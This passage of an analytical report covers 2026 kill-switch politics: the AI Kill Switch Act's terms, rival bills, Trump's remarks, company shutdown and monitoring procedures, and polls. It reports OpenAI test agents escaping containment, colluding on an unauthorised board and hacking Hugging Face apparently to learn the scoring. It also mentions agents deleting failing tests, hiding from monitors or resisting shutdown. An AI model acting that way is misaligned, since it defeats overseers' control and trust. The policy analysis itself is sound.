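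But nobody can recall a model that can't be withdrawn, even if it turns out to be dangerous. India would gain security against a cutoff by Washington but give up part of the protection that Bartiromo had asked about. The chip licences that the Future of Life Institute wanted could restore some of that protection, but they would again give somebody a remote switch, and Indian officials would naturally ask whether Americans controlled it.

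Helberg thought the drive for national AI was a mistake. In ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026), he warned that countries would spend heavily to copy existing technology, and argued that sovereignty came from inventing new things. He was speaking for the country that sells the technology, and his government had just given its customers a reason to want their own. But Vembu largely agreed with him about the cost.

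Krishnan proposed having "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply". Tandon similarly advised companies to diversify and to assume that any product with only one source could be withdrawn. This is cheaper than building everything at home, but it works only if the suppliers are under different governments. Buying from three American companies would have protected India if Anthropic had a fault, but not if Lutnick had sent letters to all three.

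The Indian government started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. It also continued to work with the United States. In November it joined another American-led agreement on AI supply chains, covering chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing, as Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported.

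## July to December: the kill switch becomes a political dispute

In July "kill switch" again meant a way to stop a dangerous system. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The test called for hacking, but not of a real company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In April Bartiromo had asked about criminals who use AI to break into banks. This time no criminal was involved, and people asked whether a company could stop its own agents.

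Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. News reports presented it as a response to the break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in drew attention to the bill and may have sped up its introduction, but Lieu had evidently been working on it already.

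### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require such companies to be able to do four things:

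- stop the system from producing any output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days.

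The power to order a shutdown would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use it only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
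- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last ground is much broader than the others because it requires no minimum amount of harm. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions, but does not limit the definition to them. An order would have to be "proportionate", so the Secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over a deleted test, but the company might have to report the incident.

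A company that received an order would have to keep the model's files and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a system that only just met the threshold.

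### How the bill fits the incidents behind it

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors said the bill dealt with the problems behind two recent incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill doesn't fit either incident very well.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer for the government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached a real company, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured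 testing", and the company would still not have offered the unreleased model to others.

Lieu's later examples have the same weakness. On 6 August he told CNBC that the bill had to pass this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By then Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and CNN reported one by a Meta model that month, but all of these happened during tests.

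Fable 5 is a different case, because nobody said it had pursued a goal of its own or caused $100 million of damage. The Secretary would have had to find that an incident "has occurred", and a worrying ability is not an incident. Read literally, the revenue test also excludes any model in its first calendar year, since a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. Nusca (2026), in *An ‘AI Kill Switch Act,’ engaged*, took the test to mean a company's revenue from AI in general, which would close that gap and may be what Lieu intended. The department could also rewrite the definitions of which companies and systems the bill covers, but not the definition of an incident.

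The bill may work better against the bank robbers in Bartiromo's question. The developer would not have intended the robbery, so the Secretary could arguably intervene if the damage reached $100 million. Long before that, the company would at least have to be able to suspend the robbers' accounts.

Press summaries made the power sound wider than it is. Lieu's office wrote of systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Nusca repeated the phrase, but "catastrophic" does not appear in the bill. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a power over models that "put human life or the economy at risk". The bill's power mostly applies after something has gone wrong, whereas a power to act on risk would have covered Fable 5.

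### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors' best argument is that no law requires a company to be able to stop its own system. Lieu said AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. He called the use of export law against Anthropic awkward. The criticism is fair, since Lutnick's letter had to ban foreigners to deal with hackers. Lieu's bill would at least give a company deadlines and a court.

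Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expected companies that could stop their agents to win customers in riskier fields. If he is right, companies have a reason to build the controls without a law, though a company racing its competitors may still put it off. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, called the bill a step in the right direction but said much more was needed. Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the spring letter to Trump, also supported the bill.

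The conservative Washington Examiner published the opposite view on 29 July in an opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid and has changed its servers' passwords to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy".

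A switch could do harm in at least two ways. Hackers might get control of it, which was Nvidia's worry about switches in chips, or officials might stop a model that hospitals and airlines depend on. The bill addresses the first risk reasonably well because it would not give the government its own switch. The Secretary would instead order the company to use controls that it mostly needs anyway. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it may require backups. The duty to consider that risk would matter most when the Secretary issues an order, but the bill does not repeat it for that decision.

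The Examiner's scenario, in which staff are locked out, is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary passwords. It is also a reason to require a company to check, before an emergency, that its model can't change those passwords.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought the discussion was premature. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and resist being turned off, and that the debate showed "how nontechnical various people are". He wanted policymakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Lieu, however, had studied computer science, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into computers on their own, the first of the two abilities Gates described.

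Gates was right about the second half, that shutdown still works. There is no sign that OpenAI was unable to stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI later said that its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So the company had lacked a timely warning rather than a switch, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not require monitoring. But monitoring only alerts people to a problem, and shutdown working now doesn't guarantee that companies will maintain it. A law could easily require both monitoring and a working shutdown.

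The German broadcaster DW raised two further doubts in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Models may become sophisticated enough to get past a switch, and the government would still rely on profit-driven companies to carry out its orders. The fines address the second doubt. The bill addresses the first only through its requirement to keep the controls working, which may become harder to meet as models improve.

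### April forgotten in July

Trump had agreed on television in April that a kill switch should exist, but the July reports by Reuters, DW, the BBC and Fortune did not mention his remark. Reuters had published it at the time. Its July report said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, and quoted no White House view on the bill.

DW represented Trump's position with his 2025 AI Action Plan, which promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan was probably a better guide to his policy than his April answer, but DW left out that answer, which was the only thing he had said about the kill switch in its headline.

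Even the bill's sponsors did not mention Trump's answer, though citing his agreement might have helped a bill with a Republican co-sponsor and a Republican president to sign it. Perhaps nobody in Lieu's office remembered the answer, or perhaps they judged that three words in passing were not worth much. Either would suggest that it had made little impression in Washington.

The BBC's report, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), instead quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had said in June that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Clark was talking about slowing AI development, not stopping a system that misbehaves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered the BBC's request for comment on the bill.

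The BBC also copied a mistake from Lieu's office, which had listed "AI and National Security Lead" among the organisations supporting the bill. The BBC named it as one of several "technology and AI safety groups", but it appears to be the job title of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whom the office's press release quotes. The institute, which had welcomed Trump's answer in April, was therefore backing the bill in July, but BBC readers would not have known this.

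### Trump's own words from August to September

In August Trump told Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* carried Reuters' account of the interview. The proposals then before Congress included Lieu's switch and a bill for independent security audits. On the day the interview appeared, an agency in Trump's Commerce Department proposed voluntary guidelines for evaluating AI systems.

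In September Trump returned to the idea of stopping a machine, saying people would "always have something to stop them". "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said, then imagined somebody deciding, "I really don't like that robot." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* wrote that he had "hinted at" the layered defences that AI companies were developing. That reading is generous, because he seems to have been picturing a robot with a part that somebody could jam or remove, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had no bodies and ran on many computers at once.

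This remark is the closest he came to repeating the April answer. But while "there should be" implies that something is missing and somebody ought to supply it, "always have" implies that people need not worry because they will be able to stop a machine when they want to, and a president who believes that has no reason to ask for a law.

On Monday 14 September, Trump said that he would himself be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Yet 15 days later he announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the technology, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported.

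Whether any of this contradicts Trump's April remarks depends on how one interprets them. If he had called for government regulation, as NPR's listeners heard in May, he reversed himself in August and again in September. If he had endorsed a government kill switch, the "conspiracy" remark is hard to reconcile with that, because a federal power to shut down models is a limit on the technology. But he never specified a government switch, and a switch that companies build and control is compatible with the August complaint, the "little gear" and the accord.

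Even his claim to be guardrail enough can be reconciled with the April answer, if the safeguard he had in mind was a president who would act when necessary. His administration had already forced two models offline in June. But this reading makes him consistent only because "There should be" commits him to so little. A more natural explanation is that he had no settled view. He agreed with a friendly interviewer in April, and five months later he was defending an industry he regarded as an American success. The "SICK conspiracy" remark conflicts with the spirit of the April answer, if not with its words.

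### John Kennedy's bill and Gavin Newsom's order

On 16 September, two days after the "conspiracy" remark, Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. This procedure lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected, which blocked the bill.

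The Senate never voted on the bill, and the number of senators who would have supported it is unknown. The headline of Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) might lead readers to think a majority voted it down, as might Giella's later, almost identical wording. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) was clearer that one man had blocked it. Still, Kennedy told Fox there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything, so he did not expect to win a vote.

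Kennedy wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but he would have let the company decide whether to use it. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs better versions of itself until people can no longer control it. Lieu's bill, by contrast, would let an official order a shutdown. Trump's answer, "There should be," didn't specify who would decide, so it supports both proposals equally.

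Kennedy's version avoids the risk of a government shutting down a model for political reasons, but it depends on the judgement of a company that would lose revenue for every hour its model was off. In June, Anthropic let a 90-minute government deadline pass because it thought the danger was exaggerated. Anthropic may have been right, but another company that disagrees with the government may be wrong.

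Paul thought it "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a single day on the Senate floor. He feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into prescription analysis. Lieu's thresholds would largely address this objection, since few medical programs cost $100 million in computing. Paul's example better illustrates the risk of depending on someone else's model. A prescription program may run on a large model built by another developer, and it would stop working if that developer switched the model off.

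Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Fox News noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had met technology executives three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and that Congress had passed no safeguards since. Paul's call for hearings was reasonable, since Kennedy was trying to pass the bill in an evening, but the Senate had already had time to hold them.

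Kennedy's attempt had little chance from the start. His bill was one of three AI proposals in the Senate that week, along with a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of them to advance. On the morning of the attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone.

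By Friday 18 September, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had signed an order to explore a kill switch. According to AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026), he said he was acting because Trump was doing nothing. AFP also described him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, so he had a reason to contrast himself with the president.

Trump had not acted on the kind of switch he agreed to in April, and Newsom's criticism is accurate to that extent, but "nothing" was an exaggeration given the events of June. An order to explore is also a modest step, because it does not require any company to install anything. If California later passed a law, Trump's task force on state AI laws might challenge it.

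### How companies say they would stop their own systems

While politicians argued about who should control a kill switch, companies were describing the ones they already had. Axios explained that there is no single button, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. A company has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene, then stop the agents and cut off what they need to keep running.

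OpenAI rebuilt its procedure after the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI system reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works, and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agent therefore stops by default if nobody can work out what is happening, whereas Knight Capital's staff in 2012 kept trading while they looked for the fault. OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

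In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a central system can stop a job's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That covers only carrying out the order, so the whole process could still take more than half an hour if staff used all the time they had to investigate. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

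OpenAI also stopped work on a much larger scale when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause, which no law required, is the best evidence from these months that a company will use its own switch, as Kennedy's bill assumed, although pausing research inconveniences fewer customers than withdrawing a product.

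According to Axios, Anthropic was focusing more on detection than on automatic shutdown. Its automated monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person. This approach is close to what Gates recommended.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the passwords and permissions that an agent needs. An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. MuleSoft claims that a stop order works "even if the agent tries to evade it". The product is the most literal answer available in 2026 to Bartiromo's question about a switch "for some of these AI agents", though it works only on the customer's own agents.

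Private companies hold all of these controls and supplied the descriptions themselves. Under Lieu's bill, officials could inspect a company to confirm that it had obeyed an order.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. On 19 November, Newsweek published Giella's review of his statements on a kill switch, since he might soon have to decide whether to sign one into law. The July reports had ignored an answer he gave on the subject.

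A series of technology failures that month, affecting Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration among others, had added to public worry. The administration said the failures were unrelated and not caused by a cyberattack. A kill switch would not have prevented them, and if anything they illustrated how much stops when a widely used system goes down without warning.

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast reported that his bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of the month. Lieu wanted it passed in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, when the House would be friendlier but Trump would still be president.

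The kill switch bill's fate is tied to a dispute over state laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that Congress could not agree on a national framework for AI. As introduced, a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and openness about risks. Lieu accepts that a federal standard may replace weaker state laws, but he would reject one that prevents states from going further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act with others, published an outline on 19 November that moved towards his position.

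Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to the wording of Bartiromo's question. The bill, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal agency write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. Gottheimer complained that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could tell who had built them. This may be the more useful place to begin, because a criminal's agent has to be found before it can be stopped, but the standards would not by themselves be binding.

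### What the polls asked

Campaigners say the public is firmly on their side. Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that 81% of voters in his group's own poll, taken just before the election, wanted candidates who support AI safety. Giella's article doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. The poll is weak evidence of support for a kill switch because, as Steinhauser described it, the question was about candidates and safety in general, and few people would tell a pollster that they prefer a candidate who is against safety.

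Lieu's office cited a more relevant figure. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours tighter rules for AI, 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. The press release calls the poll "recent" but gives no dates, sample or wording. The wording matters a great deal. A question such as "Should companies be able to turn off a dangerous AI?" mentions no drawbacks and encourages people to say yes. They might answer differently if the pollster asked whether a member of Trump's cabinet should be able to turn off a system that their employer or hospital uses.

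Independent polling points in the same direction, but less strongly. In the University of Pennsylvania survey that NPR cited in May, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In mid-September, the Pakistani newspaper that carried Anadolu's report on Kennedy also ran a headline about a poll in which a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. The 65% and 81% figures come from different questions, so the gap between them does not mean that opinion shifted or that either pollster was wrong. A person can want safer AI and still think the government has done enough.

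Neither of those two results concerns a kill switch. Searches found no independent poll that asked about one, and no poll at all that asked about Trump's April remark. The 86% figure is the closest measure of public opinion on the idea he agreed with, but it comes from a group that has taken a side in the debate, and it measures support for companies being able to shut a system down rather than for officials ordering them to.
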